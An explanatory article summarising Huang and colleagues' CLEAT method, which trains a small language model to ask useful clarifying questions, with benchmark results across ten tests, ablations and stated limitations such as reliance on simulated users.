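With both choices counted, the arrival question would appear in about 82% of such comparisons and the seat question in about 27%. If CLEAT trained on these results directly, the agent would learn more about arrival times just because the controller had picked that question more often. CLEAT therefore divides each question's contribution by the question's chance of appearing, and weights it by how likely the agent was to ask that question.

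A question's value changes as the agent improves. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a program that calculates an average from a file, without saying which column to use. Before training, the agent used the first column. After training, it wrote a program that let the user name the column, which made asking about it less necessary. In another case, the user said she wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied the phrase into a search that failed, while the trained one understood the preference and found a suitable trip. Here training made the question useful, because the agent could now act on the answer.

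After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted gain and checks again after each answer. Once no question has a predicted gain above zero, it leaves the rest of the conversation to the agent.

### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and tested it in ten settings. The table compares the trained model with the same model before this training and with the best of 12 other methods in each setting. Scores are averages over three runs, given as percentages except for Intention, which awards points for each detail the agent recovers.

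| Test | What the agent has to do | Before training | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Learn preferences and recommend a trip | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Turtle | Work out a hidden explanation | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.8 |
| Intention | Recover details missing from a request | 185.5 | 200.0 | 209.2 |
| Telepathy | Identify something by asking questions | 49.1 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Airline | Customer service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
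| Retail | Customer service | 20.9 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom | Customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| IN3 | Ask only if the request is incomplete | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| AskMind | Answer after a detail has gone missing | 38.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| AskOverconfidence | Answer when the user believes something false | 57.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

CLEAT had the highest average in every test, but its lead was clear only in Travel and IN3. In Turtle, Airline, Telecom, AskMind and AskOverconfidence, the lead was smaller than the standard deviation across CLEAT's own three runs. On IN3, the trained agent asked before answering in 85.6% of the incomplete requests. It judged 84% of all requests correctly, including the complete ones, so the improvement did not come simply from asking every time.

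The Travel test rewards some questions directly, because it gives points for finding out the user's preferences as well as for a good search and recommendation. This may explain part of CLEAT's large gain there, but it can't explain all of it. GRPO, a standard method that reinforces whichever attempts score above average, scored only 42.3 on Travel, and 44.8 when given the same list of possible questions as CLEAT.

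Further tests suggest that the agent itself learned something, since it still scored 59.5 in Travel without the controller's guidance. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller early and trained only the agent, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they tried. This supports their view that predictions about an untrained agent go out of date as it improves.

They also compared CLEAT with CollabLLM's method of rewarding later turns. CLEAT judged 84% of IN3 requests correctly, compared with 68% for CollabLLM's method, and answered 48% of AskMind questions correctly, compared with 45%. They trained their own version of CollabLLM's method on a fixed set of simulated conversations, so these results may understate how well the original performs.

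An agent can answer correctly without clearing up everything it should have, because it can guess the missing details. On AskMind, CLEAT answered 48% of the questions correctly but recovered every missing detail in only 35%. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose to 50% while complete recovery fell to 32%.

In one AskMind problem, the agent must find an odd number $t$ whose inverse is $t+2$, but the problem leaves out the modulus, the number that defines "inverse" here. CLEAT's agent asked for the modulus, learned that it was 23 and found the answer, 17. Agents trained with two other methods assumed a modulus and solved the wrong problem.

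All these results come from simulated users. The same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the user in training and testing, and also judged answers in tests that needed a judge, so the agent may have learned habits that suit that model. Simulated users are hard to avoid with CLEAT because it has to return to the same moment five times, each time with a user who wants the same thing and remembers nothing of the other attempts. Huang and colleagues leave real users, and users whose goals change, to future work.

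CLEAT also applies no penalty for taking up the user's attention unless a benchmark penalizes questions. Each question uses one of a limited number of turns, but if enough turns remain, the controller will ask whenever the predicted gain is above zero. To protect a teacher's attention, a designer could subtract a penalty from each predicted gain and raise that penalty with every question the agent has already asked.
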